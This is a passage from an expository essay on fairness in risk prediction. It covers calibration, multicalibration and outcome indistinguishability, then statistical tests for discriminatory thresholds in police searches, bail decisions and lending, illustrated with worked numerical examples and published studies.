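This result has serious limits. Changing the forecasts for a few days, or a few defendants, makes no difference in an endless series, so the theorem does not determine the risk of any particular person. It also doesn't provide a method for finding valid forecasts, and Dawid notes that no method can guarantee them in general. The valid probabilities also change if the forecaster gets better information.

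Individual risk in this sense depends on the information the forecaster has. It can be 40% even if the world is deterministic, as long as the forecaster lacks the facts that would determine the outcome. Dawid adds that nobody should judge forecasts by how close they come to objective individual risks, because "there are no such things!"

Dawid suggests that, for parole hearings, a law could specify a short list of characteristics to consider. The assessments would be less precise than a full study of the prisoner, but easier to test against outcomes. A prisoner could still appeal on the ground that the list left out something relevant to their case. This seems a sensible compromise, although the choice of characteristics would determine who was near the threshold.

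### Multicalibration

Dawid's fourth test covers every subset that the information can define, which is too many to check with limited data. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposes a version that a designer can achieve. The designer first chooses groups, which can overlap and can be as specific as "unemployed men under 30 with two earlier arrests", provided that each is large enough to measure.

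For each group S and each predicted value v, let S_v be the members of S whose prediction is v. The predictor is *multicalibrated* if, for every group in the collection,

$$\left|\,v-\text{average risk in } S_v\,\right|\le\alpha$$

where α is a small tolerance. The definition ignores a small share of each group, because some of the sets S_v may be too small to measure. "Risk" here means the probability given all the information the algorithm has. Nobody observes it, but in a large set its average is close to the share of people who have the outcome.

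To build such a predictor, the algorithm starts with a candidate and searches for a group and a predicted value that fail the test. It shifts the predictions for those people to match their outcomes, then searches again. Each correction brings the candidate closer to the underlying risks, so the process has to stop. The amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so it is feasible to cover a great many of them. The search takes longer as groups are added, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that no general shortcut is likely to exist.

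Multicalibration is stricter than ordinary calibration, as the two-level record in Robin's table shows. Its risks are calibrated for group A as a whole, but it gives 63.3% to 200 people whom a better record would place at 40%. If the collection of subgroups includes those 200 people, the predictor fails multicalibration. A lender or court that multicalibrates its predictor can't give all members of a group the same average score if the collection contains a subgroup that does much better.

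Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also use a weather example to explain why they test calibration rather than error rates. A forecaster predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in city A, and a 20% chance on each of ten days in city B. It rains on eight days in A and two in B, matching the forecast rates. The mayor of city A still complains that the forecaster was much more pessimistic about A's sunny days than about B's. If the forecaster had issued a warning whenever the chance of rain exceeded 50%, the false positive rate would have been 100% in A and zero in B.

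The answer to the mayor is that nobody could have picked out the sunny days in advance. Group A's false positive rate likewise averages over people the court could identify only afterwards. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that unequal error rates are not necessarily a sign of discrimination when outcomes are uncertain. They allow that someone might still want to equalize the rates to correct for past discrimination.

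Multicalibration reduces the reference class problem but doesn't solve it. Hu points out that multicalibration helps interpret a person's score only insofar as the collection of groups includes the right one for that person. Two multicalibrated predictors can also differ in the scores they give many individuals.

### Outcome indistinguishability

In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) ask what would count as evidence against a predictor. For example, a medical board might audit a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving for five years. The board receives some patients' files with their real outcomes and others with simulated outcomes in their place. If the program gave a patient a 70% chance of survival, the patient survives in the simulation with a probability of 70%.

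The board runs a test on each file that answers 1 or 0. If no test in a given class can tell the two kinds of file apart, the predictor satisfies *outcome indistinguishability*. Formally, for every test T in the class,

$$\left|\Pr[T(\text{person, real outcome})=1]-\Pr[T(\text{person, simulated outcome})=1]\right|\le\varepsilon$$

Suppose the predictor gives 40% to all 200 people in group A whom the original record placed at that level. Consider a test that outputs 1 when someone is in that set of 200, is unemployed and has the outcome. It outputs 1 for 65 of A's 1,000 people with real outcomes, but for only about 40 with simulated ones. The gap is about 2.5 percentage points, so the test refutes the predictor if ε is one percentage point. A board could not run this test without knowing who was unemployed.

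Dwork and colleagues define four levels of scrutiny. At the first, the board sees only the people and their outcomes. At the second, it also sees the prediction for each person, and passing the tests is then essentially equivalent to multicalibration. At the third, the board can ask for predictions about anyone, including invented patients. At the fourth, it can read the program's code.

A predictor can pass the tests at the first two levels without being much more complex than the tests themselves. At the third level, under standard assumptions about which computations are hard, there are cases where no reasonably efficient predictor can pass even simple tests. Dwork and colleagues see this as a scientific reason to let auditors of court algorithms at least query them, since auditors who have only a list of past predictions can run only weaker tests.

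Data can refute a set of individual probabilities, but passing every feasible test does not prove that they are the true ones. For example, if the outcome is already fixed as yes for half of a population and no for the other half, and no feasible computation can tell the two halves apart, a predictor that gives everyone 50% will pass every feasible test, although each individual's true probability is 0 or 1.

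### Reconciling two models

When two models conflict, the disagreement itself is useful evidence. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, prove that two parties who accept the same data can't hold on to substantially different models unless they refuse to improve them. They set a gap ε that counts as disagreement and a share α of the population on which they will tolerate it. Their procedure then has five steps:

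1. Find everyone for whom the two predictions differ by more than ε. If they make up less than a share α of the population, stop.
2. Divide these people into those to whom the first model gives the higher risk and those to whom the second does.
3. In each part, compare each model's average prediction with how often the outcome occurred, using data that neither model was trained on.
4. Find the largest discrepancy, measured as the part's share of the population times the square of the gap. Shift that model's predictions for everyone in that part by the size of the gap.
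5. Return to the first step.

One of the two parts contains at least half of the disputed people. The models' average predictions there differ by more than ε, so at least one model's average is off by at least ε/2. Correcting it reduces that model's mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. The error can't fall below zero, so the process must end.

This example applies the procedure to Robin's two models, with ε at 5 percentage points and α at 1%, and treats group A as the whole population. For the 40 unemployed people with stable housing, the first model predicts 65% and the second 15%, but the outcome occurs for 25%. The procedure lowers the first model's prediction for them by 40 points. It makes the same correction to the second model for the 40 employed people with unstable housing. Two 10-point corrections then bring both models to 25% for all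 80 people.

The court would now flag none of the 80, including Robin, whichever model it used, and its mistakes in group A would fall from 190 to 170. The two original models were equally accurate, but the data allowed a more accurate one. Roth and colleagues explain predictive multiplicity in general the same way. It arises when designers consider only one type of model, and the reconciled model can fall outside that type.

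The procedure guarantees that the two models agree, but they can still both be wrong. Both still give 65% to the 60 people who are unemployed and have unstable housing, although the outcome occurs for 92% of them. The procedure misses this error because it only checks predictions on which the models disagree. A third model could expose it. Roth and colleagues also describe "contestable" models, which let anyone name a group for which they think the predictions are wrong. If the group is large enough and the error is big enough, the model changes. One dataset can support a very large number of such challenges.

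The amount of data needed does not depend on how complex the models are or how many features they use. Apart from constants and logarithms, the theorem requires about 1/(α³ε²) people. That is 100,000 people when α is 10% and ε is 10 points, and 400 million when α is 1% and ε is 5 points. These amounts guarantee success, and less may be enough in practice, but the proof alone is of little use to a county with a few thousand defendants.

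Roth and colleagues also consider someone called Kasey, one of the 1% of people about whom the models still disagree. The models' agreement about everybody else doesn't help Kasey. They answer that when such people are few, an institution can feasibly send their cases to a panel of experts or use the more favorable prediction.

This answer doesn't work for some people at the margin. If the threshold is 50% and the two models estimate someone's risk at 48% and 52%, the estimates are within 5 points of each other but lead to opposite decisions. Society loses little in expectation either way, because flagging and not flagging are about equally good at the threshold, but the decision could determine whether the defendant is jailed or released.

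### What becomes of the margin

The arithmetic of inframarginality holds even if sceptics are right that individuals have no risk of their own, because it doesn't require individual probabilities. "Robin has a 40% risk" can be replaced by "the outcome occurs for 80 of the 200 people with Robin's record." A group's false positive rate depends on how many of its members have each kind of record, how often the outcome occurs among them, and the threshold, all of which are frequencies.

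The argument for a single threshold also holds whether or not each person has a true risk of their own. A court that detains people whose records carry a 20% risk, while releasing as many whose records carry a 30% risk, could still prevent more crime by swapping those decisions.

However, whether someone is "near the margin" then depends on both the person and the set of features used. Robin was 8 points below a 50% threshold under the first record, 13 points above it under the second and 10 points below it under the third, so anyone who calls Robin a borderline case, or a clear one, has to specify the record.

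This weakens the moral claim that equally risky people should receive the same treatment. Two people at 40% may turn out to be at 15% and 65% once the court asks about their jobs. They were equally risky only as far as the court knew, so a single threshold treats them fairly only if the court was entitled to stop asking questions there. (A court could also stop there on purpose.)

Doubting that individuals have risks is no particular reason to prefer group error rates, because those rates also depend on the record. In Robin's table, A's false positive rate went from zero to 38%, 17%, 23% and back to zero as the record changed, though the people and the threshold stayed the same. The risk attached to a record and the false positive rate are both averages over groups, but a court can identify everyone with Robin's record when it makes its decision, while it can identify the people who will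 not reoffend only afterwards. That is a good reason to judge the court's conduct by the risk attached to a record. It matters less to someone who wants to know which group bore the mistakes.

If 60% of people with a certain record reoffend, then a defendant with that record had a 60% risk in the only sense the court could use, even if the defendant never reoffended. Whether that risk justified the flag depends on the threshold and on the quality of the information in the record. Checking the 60% figure requires outcomes for hundreds of other people and a judgment that they were similar enough to count, so no one can check it by studying the defendant alone.

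## Whether unequal thresholds can be detected from outcomes

When a court applies a fixed cutoff to a score, an auditor can look up the cutoff, but most decision-makers leave no such record. A police officer who searches a car does not write down the driver's risk or the level of risk that would justify a search, and may never have put a number on either. If fairness depends on the threshold, researchers have to infer the threshold from what officers, judges and lenders decided and how those decisions turned out.

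### Becker's outcome test

The most common approach is a *benchmark test*, which compares decision rates across groups. If police search Black drivers more often than white drivers, they may be using a lower threshold for Black drivers, or they may be responding to differences between drivers that the researcher cannot see.

Gary Becker proposed looking at how well the decisions turn out instead. If Black borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank has presumably been turning away Black applicants who were as creditworthy as some of the white applicants it accepted. This is the *outcome test*. In police searches, success means finding contraband, and the direction is reversed. A lower *hit rate*, the share of searches that find something, suggests that officers search members of that group on weaker suspicion. (The hit rate is the precision of the decision to search.)

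The outcome test uses the average result for everyone searched to judge the standard applied to the least suspicious of them. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, by Camelia Simoiu, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, gives a simple example of how this fails. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%. The hit rate is then 75% for white drivers and 50% for Black drivers, which looks like discrimination against Black drivers, although everyone faced the same threshold. No driver's chance is close to 10%, so the hit rates can't show whether officers applied that threshold to both groups.

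Some researchers studying mortgage lending knew of this problem by 1993, and Ian Ayres gave the first detailed account of it in 2002, in work on police searches.

### A model in which everyone is at the margin

The fallacy would cause no error if everyone the police searched had the same risk. Knowles, Persico and Todd (1999), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, argue that drivers' behavior makes their risk equal.

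Suppose an officer gains 1 from finding drugs and loses 0.3 from each search, so the officer's threshold is 30%. If 40% of one kind of driver carried drugs, officers would search all of them, and carrying drugs would stop being worthwhile. If only 20% did, officers would search none of them, and more would start carrying drugs. The situation is stable only when exactly 30% of every kind of driver carry drugs, which makes officers indifferent to searching any given driver. Officers then search each kind of driver just often enough to make those drivers indifferent to carrying drugs. That probability is u/(u + j), where u is what the driver gains by carrying drugs without being searched and j is what the driver loses if caught.

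In this model, officers more often search drivers who have more to gain from carrying drugs, but those drivers are no more likely to be carrying them. Every driver's probability of carrying drugs equals the search threshold, so the average hit rate does too. Knowles and colleagues treat prejudice as a lower perceived cost of searching one race, which would directly lower the hit rate for that race.

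Knowles and colleagues applied the test to 1,582 searches on Interstate 95 in Maryland between January 1995 and January 1999. Black drivers made up 63% of those searched. They report that police found drugs in 34% of searches of Black drivers and 32% of searches of white drivers, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.33). They concluded that the police might have searched Black drivers more often only because that was an efficient way to find drugs. The hit rate for Hispanic drivers was 11%, which in their model implies prejudice, although it comes from only 97 searches.

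The conclusion about Black drivers depends on the model's strong assumption that drivers know how likely they are to be searched and adjust their behavior completely. If they don't, some stay far above the threshold, and Ayres's objection applies in full. Knowles and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, with a limited number of officers, a small group with a strong motive might carry drugs all the time. The hit rate for that group would then exceed the threshold.

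The model also predicts the same hit rate for every characteristic that officers can see. This prediction fails in the North Carolina data that Simoiu and colleagues studied. Officers who searched because they had noticed suspected contraband found contraband 52% of the time, compared with 29% for all searches. Carrying drugs can leave visible signs, such as a bag on the seat, and a driver who shows them has a probability of carrying contraband well above any plausible search threshold.

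Anwar and Fang (2006), in *An Alternative Test of Racial Prejudice in Motor Vehicle Searches*, avoid the assumption that drivers adjust by comparing officers of different races. If no officers are prejudiced, the ranking of driver groups by search rate should be the same for officers of every race, and so should the ranking by hit rate. If white troopers searched Black drivers at a higher rate than white drivers, and Black troopers did the reverse, at least one group of troopers would have to be prejudiced. In Florida, Anwar and Fang found that troopers of different races searched differently, but found no significant evidence that some were more prejudiced than others. They call their test only a partial solution, and it would miss any prejudice that all the troopers shared.

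In *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement*, Persico and Todd defend the original test by showing that it still works when officers differ in their prejudices and drivers differ in their motives. Their version still requires an equilibrium between police and drivers, the assumption that critics doubt.

### Estimating thresholds and risk distributions together

Simoiu and colleagues estimate the thresholds themselves. Their *threshold test* uses four facts about each traffic stop: the driver's race, the officer's police department, whether the officer searched, and whether the search found contraband. It assumes that each stop happens in three steps:

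1. The officer sees the driver and forms an accurate estimate of the chance that the driver has contraband. The model draws this number from a risk distribution for drivers of that race in that department.
2. The officer searches if the number is at or above the department's threshold for that race.
3. If there is a search, it finds contraband with exactly that probability.

Each risk distribution is a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 defined by two numbers, its mean and how tightly risks cluster around that mean. The curve already includes the effect of anything the officer noticed but did not record, such as nervousness, so the researcher doesn't need to know what the officer saw.

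Search rates and hit rates alone cannot determine the thresholds. Four racial groups and 100 departments make 400 combinations, each with two unknown numbers for the curve and one for the threshold, for a total of 1,200 unknowns. The data supply only 800 numbers, a search rate and a hit rate for each combination. Simoiu and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that each curve combines an effect of race, the same in every department, with an effect of the department, the same for every race. For example, if stopped Hispanic drivers have lower odds of carrying contraband than stopped white drivers in one town, their odds are lower by the same proportion in every town. Under this assumption, 206 numbers describe the curves instead of 800. Adding the 400 thresholds gives 606 unknowns, fewer than the 800 observed rates.

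They fit the model by Bayesian inference. A computer draws thousands of combinations of values for the unknowns, favoring those that make the observed searches and hits likely, then averages the draws to get the estimates. When a department has stopped few people from a group, the method pulls the department's estimates for that group towards the statewide pattern.

The data cover 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina from 2009 to 2014.

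| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14–16% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3–10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5–8% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11–16% |

The hit rates for white and Black drivers differ by only three percentage points, but the estimated threshold for white drivers is about twice the threshold for Black drivers. The lower hit rate for Asian drivers suggests discrimination, but their estimated threshold is close to the one for white drivers.

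The outcome test misleads most clearly in Raleigh. Police there searched 4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches, respectively. The outcome test therefore indicates discrimination against white drivers. The threshold test indicates the opposite, with an estimated search threshold of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. In the fitted model, a small number of Black drivers had a very high probability of carrying contraband, and searches of those drivers raised the average hit rate.

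Some independent evidence supports this explanation. Stops of Black drivers in Raleigh were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by suspected contraband the officer had noticed. Simoiu and colleagues also point out that the benchmark, outcome and threshold tests all suggest discrimination against Hispanic drivers in Raleigh, which makes the outcome test for Black drivers the exception.

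### How far the thresholds depend on the model

The narrow intervals in the table do not account for the possibility that the model's assumptions are wrong. In a later paper, *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) write that the threshold test is sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone do not determine its estimates. If the effect of race on drivers' risks varied from one department to another, that variation could appear in the model's estimates as a difference in thresholds.

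The fitted model reproduces the observed search rates almost perfectly and the hit rates to within about three percentage points. This fit is only limited evidence that the inferred thresholds are correct, because a model with 606 unknowns should be able to match 800 numbers fairly well, and very different thresholds can produce the same rates.

Simoiu and colleagues also ran more informative checks. They replaced race with the day of the week, then with the season, and found only small differences in thresholds, as one would hope. When they simulated officers whose thresholds varied randomly from stop to stop, the gaps between groups persisted. Black and Hispanic drivers also still had lower thresholds than white drivers when they split the data by year, time of day, age or sex.

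They then counted only searches for which the officer claimed probable cause, a stricter legal standard, and left out those that might have happened because the driver was on probation. The estimated thresholds became 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers. White drivers still had the highest threshold. But the Hispanic threshold more than tripled while the Black threshold barely changed, so the order of the estimates seems more trustworthy than their size.

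These checks cannot test some explanations. Officers might search on weaker suspicion when they expect to find cocaine rather than marijuana, but the records do not include the suspected offense. A search may also take less effort in a heavily policed neighborhood. Either difference could produce lower thresholds for Black drivers without any officer treating race as a reason to search.

### Judges who differ in leniency

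When a court assigns cases to judges roughly at random, researchers can observe outcomes at the margin without assuming a shape for the risk distributions. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018) developed this method for pretrial release decisions.

Suppose a court has a strict judge and a lenient one. Out of every 100 white defendants, the strict judge releases 60, and 12 of them miss a hearing or commit a crime before trial. The lenient judge releases 70, and 16 of them do. Random assignment makes the two groups of defendants alike, so the ten extra releases account for the four extra cases of misconduct. The misconduct rate at the margin is therefore 40%, although the average among released defendants is 20% for the strict judge and 23% for the lenient one. If ten extra releases of Black defendants led to only two extra cases, the rate at their margin would be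 20%, and the judges would be detaining Black defendants at a much lower level of risk than white defendants.

This calculation assumes that the judges would release defendants in the same order, so that the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would and ten more. If the lenient judge instead released 25 people whom the strict judge would have detained, and detained 15 whom the strict judge would have released, the lenient judge would still release ten more people overall. But the four extra cases would then be the difference between those two groups, not the outcomes of ten marginal defendants.

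In data from Miami and Philadelphia, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang found more misconduct among marginal white defendants than among marginal Black ones. They concluded that bail judges were biased against Black defendants, and that inexperienced and part-time judges were more biased than others. They thought inaccurate stereotypes about the danger of releasing Black defendants were a likely cause.

### Whether the margin reveals bias

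*On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) argues that even perfect knowledge of outcomes at the margin may not show whether a judge is biased. In the paper's model, a judge releases a defendant whose expected misconduct is no higher than a cutoff. The cutoff combines the harm that detention would do, the judge's errors in predicting misconduct, and any taste for treating one race differently. Each part can depend on things other than race, such as whether the defendant has a job or children.

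For example, a judge might accept a risk of 40% for defendants with children and 20% for those without, whatever their race. Suppose half of the white defendants at their cutoff have children, but only a quarter of the Black defendants at theirs do. The average risk at the margin is then 30% for white defendants and 25% for Black ones. The judge appears biased against Black defendants despite applying the same standards to both races.

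A biased judge can also pass the test. If the judge used a cutoff of 35% for Black defendants with children and 15% for those without, and three quarters of the marginal Black defendants had children, the average risk at the margin would be 30% for both races.

These errors can occur even if Black and white defendants are equally likely to have children. The mix of parents and non-parents at the margin also depends on how many parents of each race have risks close to 40%, and how many non-parents have risks close to 20%. When the cutoff varies between people, the average risk at the margin combines different cutoffs, so it again depends on the shape of the risk distributions.

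Canay and colleagues show that the test is valid if a judge's cutoff depends only on the defendant's race and on other facts the researcher can see and adjust for. Economists call this an extended Roy model. They criticize Arnold, Dobbie and Yang's bail study for using a more flexible model, which allows researchers to measure outcomes at the margin but not to infer bias from them.

Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, replies with a different definition of bias, based on the judge's legal mandate, which in bail cases is to control misconduct before trial. Hull calls a judge unbiased if the judge's decisions are consistent with accurately predicting misconduct from some body of information, which may include race, and applying one cutoff to everyone. An unbiased judge's marginal defendants would all have the same risk, so the misconduct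 rate at the margin would be equal for the two races. If the rates differ, the judge is biased by this definition.

A difference between groups in misconduct at the margin could come from prejudice, a mistaken stereotype, or concern for something outside the judge's mandate. The comparison cannot distinguish these causes, and Hull counts them all as racial bias. Hull adds that a judge who predicts accurately releases the safest defendants first, so misconduct at the margin should rise as the judge releases more people. If it doesn't, the judge's predictions are poor or the judge has another aim.

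Hull also objects that Canay and colleagues' definition of bias requires the researcher to specify everything the judge knew. Suppose a judge overlooks part of every defendant's file, predicts accurately from the rest, and uses one cutoff. The test may be uninformative about this judge under their definition, but the judge passes it under Hull's, which seems the better answer.

The two sides mostly agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether the judge who is lenient to parents is biased. By Hull's definition the judge is biased, having strayed from the mandate in a way that affects the races differently. But Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that detaining a single parent may be more harmful. On that view, a gap at the margin is a reason to find out what the judge was weighing but does not yet prove unfairness.

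A judge or officer may also not use a threshold at all. In *Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Cannot Be Justified by Efficiency*, Feigenberg and Miller found that Texas highway patrol troopers who searched more drivers had about the same hit rate as those who searched fewer. If troopers had searched the most suspicious drivers first, the extra searches should have succeeded less often. Hull describes the typical trooper as searching almost at random among drivers with similar records, but searching minority drivers more often. Hit rates at the margin were equal across races, so these troopers passed the test while treating the races unequally.

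One way to measure such treatment is to compare people who have the same outcome. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull estimate that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between Black and white defendants in New York City arises because judges treat defendants with the same potential for misconduct differently by race. This measure is a weighted average of the gaps in the two groups' error rates, so it is inframarginal. The study found evidence both that judges were racially biased and that they used race to make accurate predictions.

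### When two unreliable tests agree

Random assignment is rare outside the courts, and police records often contain little more than counts of stops, searches and finds. Gaebler and Goel show that such counts can be enough to detect unequal thresholds. Their *robust outcome test* combines the benchmark test with the outcome test, and is positive only when both show discrimination against the same group. If police search a group more often and find contraband on its members less often, the test indicates that the group faces a lower threshold.

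The guarantee depends on the *monotone likelihood ratio property*, which holds if the ratio of the first group's risk density to the second's only rises, or only falls, as risk increases. Equivalently, the share of people at each level of risk who belong to the first group also only rises or only falls.

Groups A and B from the earlier example have this property. At 10% risk, there are 400 members of A and 600 of B, a ratio of 0.67. The ratio rises to 1 at 40% risk, 1.33 at 60% and 4 at 90%. When 700 more people at 10% risk joined A, the first ratio rose to 1.83. The ratio then fell between 10% and 40% risk before rising again, so the property no longer held.

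Gaebler and Goel's proof uses two consequences of the property. Under a single threshold, the group with the higher base rate has a larger share of its members above the threshold, and those members have a higher average risk than the other group's members above it. So if police used one threshold, they would search the group with the higher base rate at least as often as the other, and those searches would find contraband at least as often.

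Suppose police search group X more often than group Y but have a lower hit rate for X. If X has the lower base rate, a shared threshold could not explain why police search X more often, so X's threshold must be lower, and the benchmark test gave the correct result. If X has the higher base rate, a shared threshold could not explain X's lower hit rate, so X's threshold must be lower, and the outcome test gave the correct result. The conclusion is the same in both cases, so the researcher doesn't need to know which group has the higher base rate.

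Without the property, both tests can be wrong at once. Gaebler and Goel give an example in which a bank lends to everyone who is at least 50% likely to repay. It approves 50% of a red group and 38% of a blue group, and 62% of red borrowers and 67% of blue borrowers repay. Both tests suggest that the blue group faces a higher bar, but the bar is the same for both groups. The rates differ because the blue group's risks are more spread out, which makes its good and bad applicants easier to tell apart. The earlier example of red and blue drivers, in which both rates pointed to the wrong group, also violates the property.

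To see how well the condition holds in practice, Gaebler and Goel estimated risk distributions for loan applicants, defendants with COMPAS scores, pedestrians stopped by police, and law school applicants. The condition held approximately in each case. They then simulated decision-makers with many different pairs of thresholds. When the robust test gave a conclusive result, it was nearly always right, while the ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group that the simulated decision-makers had favored. This evidence is encouraging, but the risk estimates came from incomplete records, which might lack the information that made one group easier to judge.

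Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 law enforcement agencies in California in 2022. It indicated discrimination against Black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the others. The ordinary outcome test would have suggested that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people relative to Black people. Gaebler and Goel could not check whether the property held in these data, because officers recorded many details only when they searched someone.

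They also could not examine the decision to stop someone. Like the other tests, theirs cannot establish intent, because an honest overestimate of a group's risk has the same effect as a lower threshold.

By the same rule, the North Carolina figures indicate lower thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers statewide and are inconclusive for Asian drivers. When Simoiu and colleagues compared Black and white drivers in each of the 100 departments, the benchmark and outcome tests both indicated discrimination against Black drivers in 57 and against white drivers in one. The two tests disagreed in the other 42, including Raleigh, so the threshold test's findings there rest on its stronger assumptions.

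An inconclusive result can hide discrimination, especially when base rates are far apart. In the original example, the court flags 40% of group A with a precision of 75%, and 20% of group B with a precision of 67.5%. Both figures are higher for A, so the robust test is correctly inconclusive. Suppose the court then also flags all 200 members of B at 40% risk, but still flags no members of A at that risk. It now flags 40% of each group, and B's precision drops to about 54%. The robust test is still inconclusive because B's flagging rate equals A's but does not exceed it. The test could detect the discrimination only if the court also started flagging people in B at 10% risk.

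The test also does not measure how far apart the thresholds are. Gaebler and Goel suspect that bigger gaps in the two rates mean more discrimination, but they have not proved it.

### The same condition applied to algorithms

The monotone likelihood ratio property also determines which way error rates must differ when an algorithm applies the same cutoff to both groups. *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) considers a calibrated score whose higher values go with higher outcome rates and whose distributions in the two groups have this property. At any cutoff that flags some people but not everyone, the group with the higher base rate has a higher flagging rate, a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. Its precision is at least as high as the other group's.

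This supplies the condition missing from Long's claim that the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. Group A became a counterexample only after its new low-risk members made the property fail.

Camp also proves how large the gaps must be. Let p₁ be the higher base rate and p₂ the lower. At least one of these must be true:

$$\frac{\text{FNR}_2}{\text{FNR}_1}\ge\frac{p_1}{p_2}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{\text{FPR}_1}{\text{FPR}_2}\ge\frac{1-p_2}{1-p_1}$$

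Camp finds that COMPAS scores in Broward County approximately meet the conditions. With base rates of 51% and 39%, either the false negative rate for white defendants must be at least 1.31 times the rate for Black defendants, or the false positive rate for Black defendants must be at least 1.25 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratios are 1.7 and 1.9. Some popular fairness audit software treats 0.8 to 1.25 as the acceptable range for such ratios. In this county, even a calibrated score with one cutoff for everyone could at best produce ratios at the edge of that range.

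Smola and Smola's minimum is smaller because it allows a separate threshold for each group. Camp's minimum applies to a single threshold and requires an assumption about the shape of the distributions, but anyone with the scores can check that assumption. Camp warns against using the result to decide how large a gap is acceptable, because the gaps depend heavily on how risk is distributed.

An auditor can test whether an algorithm holds two groups to the same standard by comparing their outcomes at the cutoff. Hull points out that this marginal test is the same as checking calibration at that score. In Broward County, it would show that a common COMPAS cutoff sets a lower risk threshold for women than for men. The test needs no model of anyone's behavior, but it does need outcomes for people on both sides of the cutoff. A court that detains everyone above the cutoff cannot observe what they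 would have done if released.

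## Whether measured differences in risk can be trusted

The inframarginality objection attributes a gap in error rates to a difference in risk distributions, so its strength depends on how accurately risk is measured. Courts, banks and hospitals estimate risk from records, and faulty records can create an apparent difference between groups or hide a real one. An auditor using the usual metrics will catch only some of these faults.

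### Outcomes nobody observes

A court learns whether a defendant reoffends only if it releases them, and a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem (in machine learning, a "label" is a recorded outcome). The problem is worst when decision-makers know something that isn't in the record.

Suppose groups A and B each include 200 defendants whose records imply a 40% risk of reoffending. In each group, judges can tell from behavior in court, which nobody records, that 100 defendants have a 15% risk and the other 100 have a 65% risk. Judges release only the safer 100 in A, but all 200 in B. Of those released, 15 of 100 in A reoffend, compared with 80 of 200 in B. A model trained on these data would estimate the risk for the same record at 15% in A and 40% in B, although it is 40% in both.

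Calibration and error rates would not reveal this fault, because an auditor can calculate them only for people the court released, and 15% is the correct figure for the released members of A.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a similar problem in college admissions. A college that has only admitted students from certain high schools has no outcome data for students from other schools. Its predictions for strong applicants from those other schools may end up closer to the average, which would reinforce the old pattern of admissions.

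Judges are somewhat inconsistent, so some of the missing outcomes can be observed among people whom one judge released but another would have detained. As another partial remedy, ProPublica counted new offenses during the first two years that each defendant was out of jail. Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider this reasonable but note that the earlier detention may itself have made people more likely to reoffend.

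### Scores that ignore useful features

The redlining bank, which scored applicants by neighborhood alone, had outcome data for both races and still discriminated. Suppose it lends to anyone whose risk of default is below 20%. Credit histories would divide its applicants into those at 10% risk and those at 50%. In the north, 90% of applicants of each race are at 10% risk, and in the south, half are. The bank has 1,000 applicants of each race, and 800 of the Black applicants live in the south while 800 of the white applicants live in the north. Scored by neighborhood alone, applicants in the north all get a risk of 14% and applicants in the south all get a risk of 30%.

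| | Neighborhood alone | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to Black applicants | 200 | 580 |
| Loans to white applicants | 800 | 820 |
| False positive rate, Black applicants | 77% | 29% |
| False positive rate, white applicants | 17% | 11% |

Here a false positive means refusing someone who would have repaid. The neighborhood scores are calibrated, because 30% of southern applicants of either race default. But the bank refuses 400 Black applicants and 100 white ones whose credit histories indicate a 10% risk of default.

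The fault does affect the error rates, since the gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to 18 when the bank uses credit histories. But an auditor who saw only the first column could not tell how much of the gap the bank caused.

Withholding information can also shrink a gap. In the Broward County experiment, discarding information about Black defendants lowered their false positive rate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a court could use the same method to favor white defendants. If their average risk is below the threshold, the court could give them all scores close to that average and detain none of them, and the scores would still be calibrated.

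Multicalibration, a finer calibration test, would detect the problem with the bank's scores. Southern applicants with good credit histories have a score of 30% but default only 10% of the time, so the scores fail the test if the auditor's groups include those applicants. The auditor would need the credit histories to run it.

Coarse categories create a related loophole. A tool that reports only "low", "medium" or "high" risk can be calibrated even if its designer used a different cutoff for each group. Rounding done in good faith can also make a tool look slightly miscalibrated, though never by more than one category.

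### Scores that ignore group membership

COMPAS overstates women's risk by about two points across the scale, and rounding can't explain the difference. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimate that about 55% of women and 65% of men with a score of 7 reoffend. The same problem appears in their diabetes data. If the model leaves out race, a screening threshold of 1.5% corresponds to an actual risk of about 1% for white patients and 3% for Asian patients.

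An auditor can detect this fault directly by checking calibration separately for each group. But an auditor who looked only at false negative rates might well prefer the race-blind score to the accurate one, because the race-blind score's effective thresholds are fairly close to the 0.9% and 2.5% that would equalize those rates.

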